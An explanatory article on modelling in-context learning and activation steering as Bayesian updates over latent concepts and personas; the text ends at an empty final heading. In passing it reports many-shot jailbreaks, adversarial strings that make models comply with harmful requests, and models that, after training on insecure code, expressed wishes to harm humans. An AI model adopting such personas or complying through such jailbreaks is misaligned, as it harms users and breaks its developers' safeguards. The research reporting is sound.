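# In-context learning and activation steering as Bayesian belief updates

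## Demonstrations, steering vectors and Bayes' rule

In-context learning and activation steering are two ways of changing the behavior of a large language model without retraining it. In in-context learning, a user puts worked examples in the prompt before the real question, and the model's answer tends to follow their pattern. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's intermediate results while it runs. Researchers have mostly studied the two separately. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) proposed that both change the same quantity, a probability that the model in effect assigns to some unobserved concept, such as the kind of character whose answers it is producing. They argue that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence,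 describes how the two changes combine.

### Next-token probabilities and hidden states

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, a program picks one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. An experimenter can also measure the model's behavior without generating anything. If a prompt ends with a question that calls for Yes or No, the probabilities of those two tokens are a much finer measurement than a single sampled answer.

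The model computes the probabilities by passing the input through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, write that there are typically 12 to 96 or more. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and every layer updates that vector. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state, and its numbers are called activations.

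*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how each layer updates the hidden state by adding two vectors to it. An attention block gathers information from the hidden states at the current and earlier positions and adds the result to the current one. A feedforward block then computes another vector from the updated state and adds that as well. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to obtain one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

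Softmax has a property that makes the later mathematics less arbitrary than it may look. When two exponentiated logits share the same denominator, their ratio depends only on the difference between the logits:

log [ p(Yes) / p(No) ] = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

So the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities is a quantity that the network produces directly, one step before the probabilities themselves.

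### Demonstrations

A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin print a prompt that opens with a line introducing questions about high school computer science. The demonstration is a multiple-choice question about which of four growth rates is the largest asymptotically, followed by its answer, C. A second multiple-choice question is about what Python returns for "a" + "ab", and the prompt ends after the word "Answer:". The demonstration shows that the text is a quiz and that a single letter should come next, but it contains no information about Python.

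In ordinary use, demonstrations seem mostly to help the model identify a task it can already perform. Jurafsky and Martin say that even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve a system's performance, and conclude that demonstrations help mainly by conveying the task and the output format. This finding would be harder to explain if demonstrations worked mainly by teaching the subject matter.

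In-context learning is the change in behavior that results from demonstrations in the prompt. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, stay the same while the context and activations change, and the effect disappears when the conversation ends. Attention carries information forward from the demonstrations, altering the hidden state that the model uses to compute its answer. A steering vector also alters the hidden state, but more directly.

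The number of demonstrations, N, is usually small. Jurafsky and Martin advise keeping it small because each added demonstration helps less and a model may follow the particular examples too closely. Bigelow and colleagues use many more, up to 128 in a prompt, and they chose behaviors that the model rarely shows without demonstrations. Prompting with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations is called many-shot in-context learning. It lets researchers track a behavior as it goes from almost never appearing to almost always appearing.

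### Building and adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the hidden state during inference (i.e., while the trained model is running) to push behavior toward a concept. The most common recipe is the difference in means. It needs two sets of texts, one that shows the concept and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on all of them, records the activations at one chosen layer, averages them within each set and subtracts:

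d = (average activation on texts with the concept) − (average activation on texts without it)

Suppose hidden states had only three numbers. If the average with the concept were (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and the average without it (0.5, 0.5, 1.5), the steering vector would be their difference, (1.5, 0, −0.5). The second number is 0 because the two averages match there. Individual texts also differ in topic, length and wording, but averaging over many texts tends to cancel these differences unless they correlate with the concept.

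The choice of texts matters because the difference between their average activations may also include consistent differences unrelated to the concept. One precaution is to use matched pairs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) describes pairs that share a prompt and differ only in the response, which may be as short as the letter A or B. Bigelow and colleagues use Yes-or-No questions, and in their datasets Yes fits the concept for half of the questions and No for the other half. Without that balance, the difference could include a general preference for saying Yes. When no matched texts exist, a fallback from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) is to subtract the average over the whole dataset from the average over the texts that show the behavior.

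At inference, the researcher replaces the hidden state v at the chosen layer with v + m·d, where m is the steering magnitude. A positive m pushes toward the concept, a negative m pushes away from it, and m = 0 leaves the model unchanged. If d is an unscaled difference in means, m = 1 moves the hidden state by the full average gap between the two sets of texts.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts two published steering methods. Activation Addition takes the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts and adds it at one token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages the differences over many pairs, reads the activations at the last token of each prompt, and adds the vector at every position during generation. Bigelow and colleagues use the second method.

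The usual explanation for why adding a vector can strengthen a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that concepts correspond to directions in a model's hidden states. If this is true, how far a hidden state extends along a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of that direction strengthens or weakens the concept.

At the last layer, this follows approximately from the architecture. Normalization aside, the logits are a linear function of the hidden state, so adding m·d changes the difference between any two logits in proportion to m. But Bigelow and colleagues steer at a middle layer (layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, their main test model), and the layers above it include nonlinear steps, so whether the effect is still proportional at the output has to be tested. Some concepts may not have a straight direction either. Sarfati,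 Bigelow and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2 with samples from a normal distribution and found that its representations of the mean and standard deviation formed curved "belief manifolds".

### Odds, log-odds and the logistic function

Bayes' rule is easiest to use here in terms of odds. The odds of a concept c against its alternative c′ are the probability of c divided by the probability of c′. When c′ simply means "not c", this is p/(1 − p). Write x for the evidence. The rule gives the probability of c after the evidence as p(c)·p(x|c)/p(x), where p(x|c) is the probability of seeing x if c holds. Dividing this by the matching expression for c′ removes p(x), which is the hard part to calculate, and leaves

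p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [ p(c) / p(c′) ] × [ p(x|c) / p(x|c′) ]

On the left are the posterior odds, the odds after the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, the odds before it. The second is the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more probable the evidence is under the concept than under its alternative. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log Bayes factor

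Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. They are zero when the two possibilities are equally probable, positive when the concept is more probable, and negative when it is less probable. If observations are independent given which possibility is true, their Bayes factors multiply, so each observation adds the logarithm of its Bayes factor to the log-odds.

As an example, let the prior odds of a concept be 1 to 50, and let each observation be three times likelier under the concept than under its alternative. Every observation then multiplies the odds by 3, or adds log 3, about 1.10, to the log-odds. (Logarithms here are natural ones.)

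| Observations | Odds | Log-odds | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | −3.91 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 0.06 | −2.81 | 5.7% |
| 2 | 0.18 | −1.71 | 15.3% |
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.62 | 35.1% |
| 4 | 1.62 | 0.48 | 61.8% |
| 5 | 4.86 | 1.58 | 82.9% |
| 6 | 14.58 | 2.68 | 93.6% |
| 7 | 43.74 | 3.78 | 97.8% |

All seven observations carry the same weight, so the log-odds column rises in equal steps. The probability does not. The first observation adds less than four percentage points, the fourth almost 27, and the seventh about four again. The large increase around the fourth observation therefore doesn't mean that it was stronger evidence than the others.

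The function that converts log-odds z back into a probability is the logistic function:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The expression above follows from the definition of odds. If the odds are e^z, the probability is e^z/(1 + e^z), and dividing top and bottom by e^z gives 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The curve is S-shaped, equals one half at z = 0, where it is steepest, and flattens toward 0 on the left and 1 on the right. Because the exponent has a minus sign, a larger z always means a larger probability. Bigelow and colleagues switch sign conventions. Some of their equations put an extra minus sign in front of the log-odds, which gives the right answer only if σ(z) stands for 1/(1 + e^z).

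If the prior odds in the same example were 9 to 50 instead of 1 to 50, the log-odds would start at −1.71 instead of −3.91, the same value they reached before after two observations. Every later row would move up two places, so the concept would become more probable than its alternative at the second observation instead of the fourth. The curve would shift to the left without changing shape. One could not tell from the probability alone whether somebody had supplied two observations or raised the prior odds ninefold.

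### The belief-update claim

Bigelow and colleagues, at Harvard, Stanford, NTT Research and the interpretability company Goodfire, posted their paper on November 1, 2025 and revised it in March 2026. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted it for its 2026 meeting. They apply the arithmetic above to a language model by treating its behavior as expressing a belief in a latent concept, an unobserved variable such as a task or a character. They argue that demonstrations supply evidence and so add to the log Bayes factor, while a steering vector shifts the log prior odds by an amount that does not depend on the prompt. This yields three predictions. With steering held constant, the probability of an answer that fits the concept should follow a sigmoid as evidence accumulates, though in their model evidence can grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. With the prompt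 held constant, the probability should follow a sigmoid in the steering magnitude m, at least over the range in which the linear representation hypothesis holds. When both vary, their effects should add in log-odds, so a vector pushing toward the concept should reduce the number of demonstrations needed to switch the model's behavior, by an amount that a formula with four fitted numbers can predict.

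## What it means for a model to believe in a concept or persona

In the belief-update account, a belief is a weight in an average. Suppose that the answer y depends on an unobserved concept c, and that the prompt x only partly settles which concept holds. The probability of the answer is then

p(y|x) = Σ p(y|c) · p(c|x), summed over all concepts c

where p(y|c) is the probability of the answer if c holds, and p(c|x), the belief, is the share that c has in the average. Statisticians call this a mixture. The mixture weights have nothing to do with the network's trained weights. Bigelow and colleagues write an integral instead of a sum, to allow for a continuous range of concepts.

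Suppose a prompt gives a weight of 0.2 to a ruthless persona and 0.8 to a polite assistant, and a user asks whether the model would do anything to get what it wants. If the ruthless persona answers Yes with probability 0.95 and the assistant with probability 0.05, the model answers Yes with probability 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23. Demonstrations that increase the ruthless persona's weight to 0.7 raise this probability to 0.68 without changing how either persona answers.

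The formula can be tested when the same weights must fit the model's answers to many questions. With only one question, some set of weights can usually reproduce the observed probability, so the formula rules out almost nothing. Across many questions, a prompt that shifts weight toward the ruthless persona should make ruthless answers more probable whether the question is about money, friendship or work. The definition doesn't require the model to be aware of the weights or able to report them.

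### Why predicting text rewards inferring a concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, asked why a network trained only to predict text would compute such an average. They point out that the sentences in a training document usually have something in common that no single sentence states. A short Wikipedia biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a predictor that recognizes a biography from its opening can use that pattern to predict the rest.

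A toy calculation illustrates how much identifying the kind of document improves prediction. It assumes that only a nationality or an occupation can follow the words "she was", and that a nationality follows nine times in ten in half of all documents, while an occupation follows nine times in ten in the rest. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that came next. Without using the earlier text, a predictor does best by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5, for an average penalty of 0.69. If it can identify the kind of document with certainty, its average penalty falls to 0.33. If the kind of document is uncertain, it does best by averaging the two predictions, weighted by the probability of each kind of document, which is the mixture formula again.

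Xie and colleagues made the argument precise with an artificial source of text that draws a concept at random and then generates a whole document with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token at each one. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. If a language model fits this source exactly, its predictions must equal the average over concepts. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general condition, which is that for any process that first draws a task and then generates a sequence from it, the average over tasks has the lowest possible expected loss at every position. An idealized transformer, with unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimization, reaches that minimum, but real ones only approximate it. Nobody knows the list of concepts behind ordinary web text, or their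 prior probabilities, so it is only a hypothesis that a model like Llama predicts with such an average.

A prompt made up of demonstrations differs from almost all training documents. Xie and colleagues give the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". A biography that has just mentioned a nationality goes on to an occupation, not to another person, so the prompt is improbable under every concept, including the right one. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, still assigned the highest probability to "Polish" as the continuation.

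The paper's main theorem is that the right concept, θ*, can still come to dominate the model's average over concepts. Let θ be any other concept. After n examples, the likelihood of the prompt under θ divided by its likelihood under θ* is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, this ratio shrinks toward zero, and so does θ's contribution to the average. This happens when each example provides more information for distinguishing θ from θ* than is lost at the unnatural joins between examples. With enough examples, the model's most probable answer is then the best possible one. When some concepts are too similar to distinguish this way, longer examples still reduce the error.

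To test the reasoning, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on a synthetic dataset built from such concepts. In-context learning appeared in both transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, so it doesn't depend on the transformer's architecture. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and ablations of the dataset indicated that the hidden concepts were crucial. Larger networks learned better from the prompt than smaller ones even when their loss on the training text was the same. The theory can't explain this difference because it considers only the distribution of the training text.

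### Personas as hypotheses about a character

A concept in this sense can be a topic, a format, a task or the character who is speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the last case in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, and credit earlier writers with the idea. A network that learns to predict novels, speeches and forum arguments has to model the people in them, because what a person says next depends on their aims and temperament. Marks and colleagues use the word "persona" for a character that a network learns to simulate.

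The formal statement of *the persona selection model* has the same parts as the mixture. Pre-training on text gives the network a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about the Assistant, the character whose replies a chatbot produces. Post-training, in which developers adjust the network toward replies they prefer, updates that distribution. Each training example increases the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the reply and decreases the weight of those that predicted something else. The result is still a distribution, which the text of a conversation conditions further. Marks and colleagues use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, long prompts whose demonstrations show the Assistant complying with requests it would normally refuse. In their view, such a prompt is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. The prior in an in-context experiment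 is therefore the result of an earlier update during training.

"Belief" can mean two different things here. The Assistant, like a character in a novel, may believe that water boils at 100°C. The network's belief *in* the Assistant is the weight it gives that character relative to other characters. Bigelow and colleagues model only this weight.

Much of the evidence for the persona account comes from odd generalizations after training. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to programming requests, and the models' replies in unrelated conversations then expressed a wish to harm humans. Others trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and its answers then gave the number of US states as 38. Marks and colleagues explain both results by asking what sort of person would produce the training replies. Somebody who slips vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious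 or at least subversive, and somebody who uses the old bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. When the training prompts request insecure code, the broad change in behavior does not appear, although the code is essentially the same. This supports the persona account, because writing insecure code on request is poor evidence of malice. If training simply strengthened harmful output in general, the wording of the request should have mattered much less.

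Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied directions in the hidden states that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Adding such a direction induces the trait, and system prompts, examples in the prompt and fine-tuning can all raise or lower it. These results fit the belief-update account, which requires prompts and steering to act on a common internal variable. Still, Marks and colleagues warn that the representations researchers can interpret may be disproportionately the ones carried over from pre-training, which would bias the evidence in their favor. They also leave open whether something outside any persona can drive an assistant's behavior.

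### Two simplifications

The persona selection model is a verbal account and doesn't predict how many demonstrations it takes to change a model's answers. To predict that number, Bigelow and colleagues reduce the mixture to two possibilities, a target concept c and its complement c′, which stands for any behavior that doesn't fit the target. As a further simplification, they set the probability of the concept-matching answer equal to the belief p(c|x).

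How much the equation of answer and belief distorts depends on how reliably each side answers. Let h be the probability of the matching answer if the concept holds, and f its probability if the complement holds. With a belief of B in the concept, the mixture gives

p(matching answer) = f + (h − f)·B

The answer probability equals the belief B at every level only if h = 1 and f = 0. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the answer probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9. A belief of 0.99 then gives an answer probability of 0.892, and an experimenter who treats that as the belief gets log-odds of 2.1 instead of 4.6. If h is 0.9 and f is 0.3, the answer probability reaches one half when the belief is only one third, so the threshold appears to come too early. The choice of data limits these errors. The behaviors start out rare, and Bigelow and colleagues expected them to approach 100% with enough demonstrations,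 so f should be near 0 and h near 1 on average. Both may be further from these values on individual questions, and the researchers report that their formula fits averages better than raw responses.

A harder case is a model that holds a persona but gives answers that contradict it. Marks and colleagues describe how Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, worked out in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct, began its answer with No, and then reversed itself. They attribute this to a strong bias toward answering No to yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. An experimenter who measured only the probability of the first word would wrongly infer a persona that is bad at arithmetic. The balanced questions used by Bigelow and colleagues prevent such a bias from being mistaken for a persona, but the bias can still hide one. A model that answers No to every question matches the persona on exactly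 half of them, whatever it believes, so the formula would give a belief of 0.5.

Behavior can also change without any obvious change in belief. Researchers have found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that the network treats such a string as evidence that the Assistant is compliant. They think the string works more like a bug that corrupts the network's portrayal of the Assistant, at least until the reply has opened with "Sure", after which compliance is the likely continuation. If they are right, equating the model's answer with its belief would misdescribe the first step of the attack but fit the rest.

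The restriction to two concepts causes a different problem, because the complement may contain personas that resemble the target. Take a target persona, a close rival and the default assistant, with prior probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.95. Let a demonstration have probability 0.9 under the target, 0.6 under the rival and 0.1 under the assistant. Bayes' rule then gives these beliefs:

| Demonstrations | Target | Close rival | Default assistant | Odds of the target against the other two |
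|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 4.0% | 95.0% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 18.8% | 74.2% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 25.3% | 45.0% | 29.7% | 0.34 |
| 3 | 43.2% | 51.2% | 5.6% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 55.4% | 43.8% | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| 5 | 65.4% | 34.5% | 0.1% | 1.89 |
| 6 | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% | 2.85 |

Every demonstration multiplies the odds of the target against the assistant by 9, and its odds against the rival by 1.5. But the target's odds against the two combined grow by a factor of 7.5 at the first demonstration and only 1.5 at the sixth, because by then the assistant has almost no probability left and the rival is the main alternative. A two-concept formula could fit this by letting evidence grow more slowly than the number of demonstrations. The slowdown would then come from the change in the main alternative, even though each demonstration is still equally strong evidence. The model's answers can also be a misleading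 measure of its beliefs. After three demonstrations, its belief in the target is 43%, which is lower than its belief in the rival, yet it gives the matching answer 70% of the time if the next answer follows the same probabilities as the demonstrations.

Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to binary concepts as a limitation of their work. Whether it causes problems in practice depends on how a network stores its alternatives, and we can't learn that from Yes-or-No answers alone.

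### Mixture weights inside a network

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) looked for the mixture weights directly. They trained small transformers from scratch on data for which they could calculate the correct belief at every step. In one experiment, each sequence records the rolls of one of three biased dice, and the network predicts the next roll with no input identifying the die. In another, the sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probabilities for each symbol depend on the one before. A third uses linear regression, in which the network predicts the next output from pairs of inputs and noisy outputs.

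For each task, Yan and colleagues averaged the hidden states late in the sequences, when the task is no longer in doubt, and subtracted the average over all tasks. They call the result a task vector. This is the difference-in-means recipe with the overall average as the contrast. They then asked whether the hidden state earlier in a sequence is a blend of these vectors:

hidden state ≈ overall average + β₁θ₁ + β₂θ₂ + β₃θ₃ + a vector for the current token

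Here θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the task vectors, and the β's are non-negative numbers that sum to one. For the dice, the correct belief in each die is the product of the probabilities it gives to the rolls so far, divided by the sum of these products for all three dice. The β's rose and fell with the correct beliefs in all three experiments. In the Markov-chain network, they accounted for 98% of the variance in the exact posterior on held-out data, while random vectors of the same length accounted for 16%.

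A match of this kind could be a by-product that the rest of the network doesn't use. To test this, Yan and colleagues replaced the β's with randomly chosen ones partway through the computation, left the rest of the hidden state unchanged and ran the remaining layers. If the later layers use the β's as beliefs, the output should move to the mixture that the new values imply. The researchers measured the remaining gap between the output and that mixture with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, or, for regression, with the root-mean-square error.

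| Experiment | Measure | Gap before replacement | Gap after replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Linear regression | Root-mean-square error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

The controls rule out some simpler explanations. In the Markov-chain network, steering toward only the most probable task left a KL divergence of 0.09, so the later layers respond to the blend of tasks, not only to the most probable one. Swapping two of the three task vectors left 0.14, and assigning all three to the wrong tasks left 0.20, not much better than no intervention. In these networks, then, belief corresponds to an internal quantity that an experimenter can read, change and use to predict the output.

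Even there, the result holds best in the middle layers. In the last two layers of the Markov-chain network, the blend explained only 60% and 52% of the variance, as the hidden state increasingly encoded the prediction itself. The result also depends on data that a short summary can capture. When Yan and colleagues hid strings of balanced brackets among random tokens, the network tracked the entire sequence of brackets so far, and the method for finding task vectors failed. They leave open which natural data allow a short summary.

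Yan and colleagues also applied the method to personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Bigelow and colleagues mainly tested, using persona statements from the same collection. The prompt listed N statements by one persona and ended with a cue for another statement. They took the hidden state at the cue in layer 6 and fitted it as a weighted blend of three persona vectors, which they had built from other statements. As N went from 0 to 128, the weight on the persona in the prompt rose from 1/3 to 0.95, and the other two weights fell almost to zero. The results were similar in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

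Yan and colleagues call this evidence qualitative because there is no exact posterior for Llama's personas to compare the weights with. They also didn't replace the weights in Llama to see whether its answers would change to match. The fit divides all of the weight among three personas and leaves none for the model's default character. The starting value of 1/3 therefore means that the hidden state favors none of the three, not that Llama gives each a one-in-three chance before reading anything.

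### Tasks outside the stored set

A prompt may demonstrate a concept that the model never learned. If that concept has a prior probability of zero, Bayes' rule keeps its posterior at zero, whatever the evidence. The theorem of Xie and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the concept behind the prompt belongs to the family of concepts behind the training text. Bigelow and colleagues similarly accept that no amount of steering can change a belief in a concept the model doesn't represent. Yet models often learn newly invented tasks from a prompt.

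Suppose the three training dice show a six with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a new die shows a six with probability 0.5. Any weighted average of the three predictions lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the network can't reach 0.5 by adjusting its beliefs in the training dice. It could get much closer by counting sixes. For a die with six faces, Yan and colleagues derive the estimate (number of sixes + 1)/(number of rolls + 6), which gives 0.47 after 30 sixes in 60 rolls.

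Some of their transformers learned to do this. Three frequent tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks, up to 1,024, shared the remaining 10%. With few rare tasks, or early in training, the predictions were closer to a mixture over the training tasks. With many rare tasks and longer training, they were closer to the counting rule and its equivalents for the other experiments. This shift seems to happen because the network gets too little data on each rare task to memorize it, and learns a general method instead. When Yan and colleagues held the data per rare task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test, whereas making the network wider only delayed it.

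The two ways of predicting use different parts of the hidden state. On new tasks, networks with diverse training had hidden states almost perpendicular to the space that the task vectors span. When Yan and colleagues suppressed the task-vector space in the dice network, it lost more than the entire benefit of context on the frequent tasks and 12% of it on new ones. Suppressing a perpendicular space, located with separate data, removed 4% of the benefit on the frequent tasks and 96% on new ones. Of the 12 pretrained language models tested, all but Gemma-3-4B showed a similar split. As demonstrations accumulated, the hidden states for familiar word tasks, such as translating from English to French, moved toward the vector for the right task, while those for unnatural variants of the tasks stayed nearly perpendicular.

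This limits the claim that models hold beliefs over *stored* concepts more than the claim that they do Bayesian inference. The counting rule is still the exact Bayesian prediction for someone who considers every possible die, not just the three from training. But the distinction affects how to interpret persona experiments. If a prompt consistently demonstrates an invented character, matching answers may become more frequent because the model has worked out a new pattern, not because a stored persona has gained weight. The curve of answers against demonstrations could look much the same in both cases.

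### From two concepts to a space of them

*Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026) extends the account from a concept and its complement to many concepts at once. It uses the idea of a conceptual space from cognitive science, in which concepts are regions and similar concepts lie close together. A belief is then a probability distribution over the space, and it moves along a path as the model reads a text. Because the strength of the evidence in ordinary prose varies greatly from sentence to sentence, the paper studies the shape of the space and doesn't try to predict the path with a formula like the one for demonstrations.

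They gave a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct short synthetic stories, 2,500 for fitting and 500 for testing. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how well a concept applied to the story so far, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. They used six emotions, six genres and, for comparison, six arbitrary concepts. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, the sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both reverse when he rescues them.

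They also recorded the hidden states as the model read only the stories, with no question about emotions or genres. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations in layer 9, predicted the later ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts. The information was therefore present before the model was asked for it, which answers part of the worry about equating answers with beliefs.

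They compressed the ratings and the hidden states into separate low-dimensional maps and compared the distances between concepts in each. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for the arbitrary concepts. The distances between emotions in the ratings also correlated at 0.93 with distances from a 1977 study in which people rated emotion words for pleasantness and arousal. Each domain has only six concepts, and so only 15 distances to compare, which means these correlations describe a few relationships well but give little information about finer structure.

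Steering along one concept also changed the ratings for nearby concepts. A vector for sadness raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distances on the map partly predicted the size of these side effects, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions. A two-concept model would hide them because it groups happiness and anger together as "not sad". These results suggest that in the persona experiments, a vector meant for one dark trait may also strengthen related ones, which Yes-or-No questions about the target trait alone would not detect.

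The ratings are not quite beliefs in the sense of the mixture formula. In the formula, one concept's weight can rise only if the weight of others falls, but a story can be rated 8 for sadness and 7 for fear at the same time. A sadness rating of 5 might mean that the story is moderately sad, or that the model is unsure whether it is sad at all. The researchers also chose the domains and concepts by hand. They applied each concept to the story as a whole, so the method cannot yet represent a happy villain in a sad story.

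## Demonstrations as evidence

Predicting how many demonstrations it takes to change a model's answers requires knowing how much each one adds to the log-odds. Bigelow and colleagues start from a theory of how people learn categories. They weaken it because, unmodified, it predicts that a language model would learn much faster than it does.

### Counting the labels a concept gets wrong

Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, considered a learner who sees labeled objects and tries to infer the rule behind the labels. If the learner trusted every label, a single wrong prediction would eliminate a rule. Goodman and colleagues instead gave each example a small probability of being an outlier that no rule has to explain. Each label that a rule gets wrong then lowers the probability of the data by the same factor:

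p(labels | rule) ∝ e^(−kQ)

Here Q is the number of labels the rule gets wrong, and k is the log-probability that each mistake costs it.

In one of their examples, nine objects have four yes-or-no features each. The short rule "the first feature is 0" gets two labels wrong, while a longer rule gets all nine right. The prior favors short rules, so which of the two is more probable depends on k. With k = 1, the short rule ties for the highest posterior probability, at 0.234. With k = 6, the longer rule has a posterior probability of 0.059, compared with 0.027 for the short rule.

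Bigelow and colleagues treat each question in the prompt as an object and its Yes or No as the label. The target persona c predicts the answer that fits the persona, and the complement c′ predicts the opposite answer. If M of the N labels don't fit the persona, c loses kM and c′ loses k(N − M), so

log Bayes factor = k(N − M) − kM = k(N − 2M)

By this count, 20 demonstrations of which 5 contradict the persona are worth as much as 10 that all fit. Bigelow and colleagues used only prompts in which every label fits, so their experiments don't test this prediction. With M = 0, the log Bayes factor is kN, and adding the log prior odds b gives

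belief = σ(b + kN)

This is a logistic function of the number of demonstrations, like the earlier example in which each observation tripled the odds.

### Why this is too fast

Suppose a model gives the persona's answer with probability 0.018 before any demonstrations and 0.98 after 64. If the model is averaging over two concepts, the persona must give that answer at least 98% of the time, and the complement at most 1.8% of the time. Each demonstration is therefore at least 54 times more likely under the persona than under the complement, and adds at least 4.0 to the log-odds. If the log-odds start at −4, belief in the persona would reach one half after one demonstration and 98% after two.

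A much lower prior could delay the switch but not make it gradual. With prior log-odds of −64, belief would reach 50% at the 16th demonstration but would still rise from 2% to 98% between the 15th and the 17th. Setting k to 0.25 would make the curve gradual, but it assumes a persona that answers in character only 56% of the time, and such a persona can't produce matching answers 98% of the time.

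The linear formula also predicts that loss falls too quickly at the end of the curve. A model's loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. Once belief is high, a fixed gain of k per demonstration multiplies the loss by e^(−k), so the loss should fall exponentially. Bigelow and colleagues cite earlier studies, including work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which it fell far more slowly, as a power of the context length.

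### Deriving the discount

To slow the formula down, Bigelow and colleagues adapt a method that Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, had used for training. They assume that the loss on the n-th demonstration is

L(n) ≈ L(∞) + A/n^α

where L(∞) is a floor that no number of demonstrations removes, A sets the size of the excess loss above the floor, and α, the discount exponent, sets how fast the excess falls. Adding up the excess over N demonstrations, and replacing the sum with an integral, gives

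A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ ∫₀^N A·n^(−α) dn = [A/(1 − α)]·N^(1−α)

They write γ for A/(1 − α). Dividing the total by N, the evidence that the mismatch count would give if each mistake cost one unit, yields a discount factor of γN^(−α). Multiplying the undiscounted evidence N by this factor gives the final form:

log Bayes factor = γN^(1−α)

belief = σ(b + γN^(1−α))

The last line is one of the equations that Bigelow and colleagues print with the reversed sign.

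The integral slightly overestimates the sum. With α = 0.5 and A = 0.5, the integral is 4 after 16 demonstrations, whereas the sum is 3.33. The gap never exceeds 0.73, so a small change in the fitted b can offset most of it.

The exponent α must be below 1. At α = 0, evidence grows in proportion to N. At α = 1, the sum grows like log N, and the formula for γ divides by zero. Above 1, the sum converges to a finite total, so a belief with a low enough prior could stay improbable after any number of demonstrations. For example, with α = 2 and A = 1, the total is 1.64, and a belief that starts at log-odds of −4 stays below 9% probability.

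### A worked curve

With b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are −4 + √N. The last column gives a curve without a discount, with k = 0.25 so that it has the same midpoint.

| Demonstrations (N) | Log-odds | Belief | Belief without a discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.993 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99999 |

The discounted curve starts rising earlier and levels off later. The first demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds, the 16th adds 0.13 and the 64th adds 0.06. The curve is exactly logistic when plotted against √N but lopsided when plotted against N, with belief taking 12 demonstrations to rise from 12% to 50% and another 20 to reach 88%.

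The discount also makes the prior matter more. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the threshold

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

which is 16 here. If b were −8 instead of −4, the threshold would be 64. Without a discount, doubling b would only double the threshold, to 32.

### What the slowdown could be

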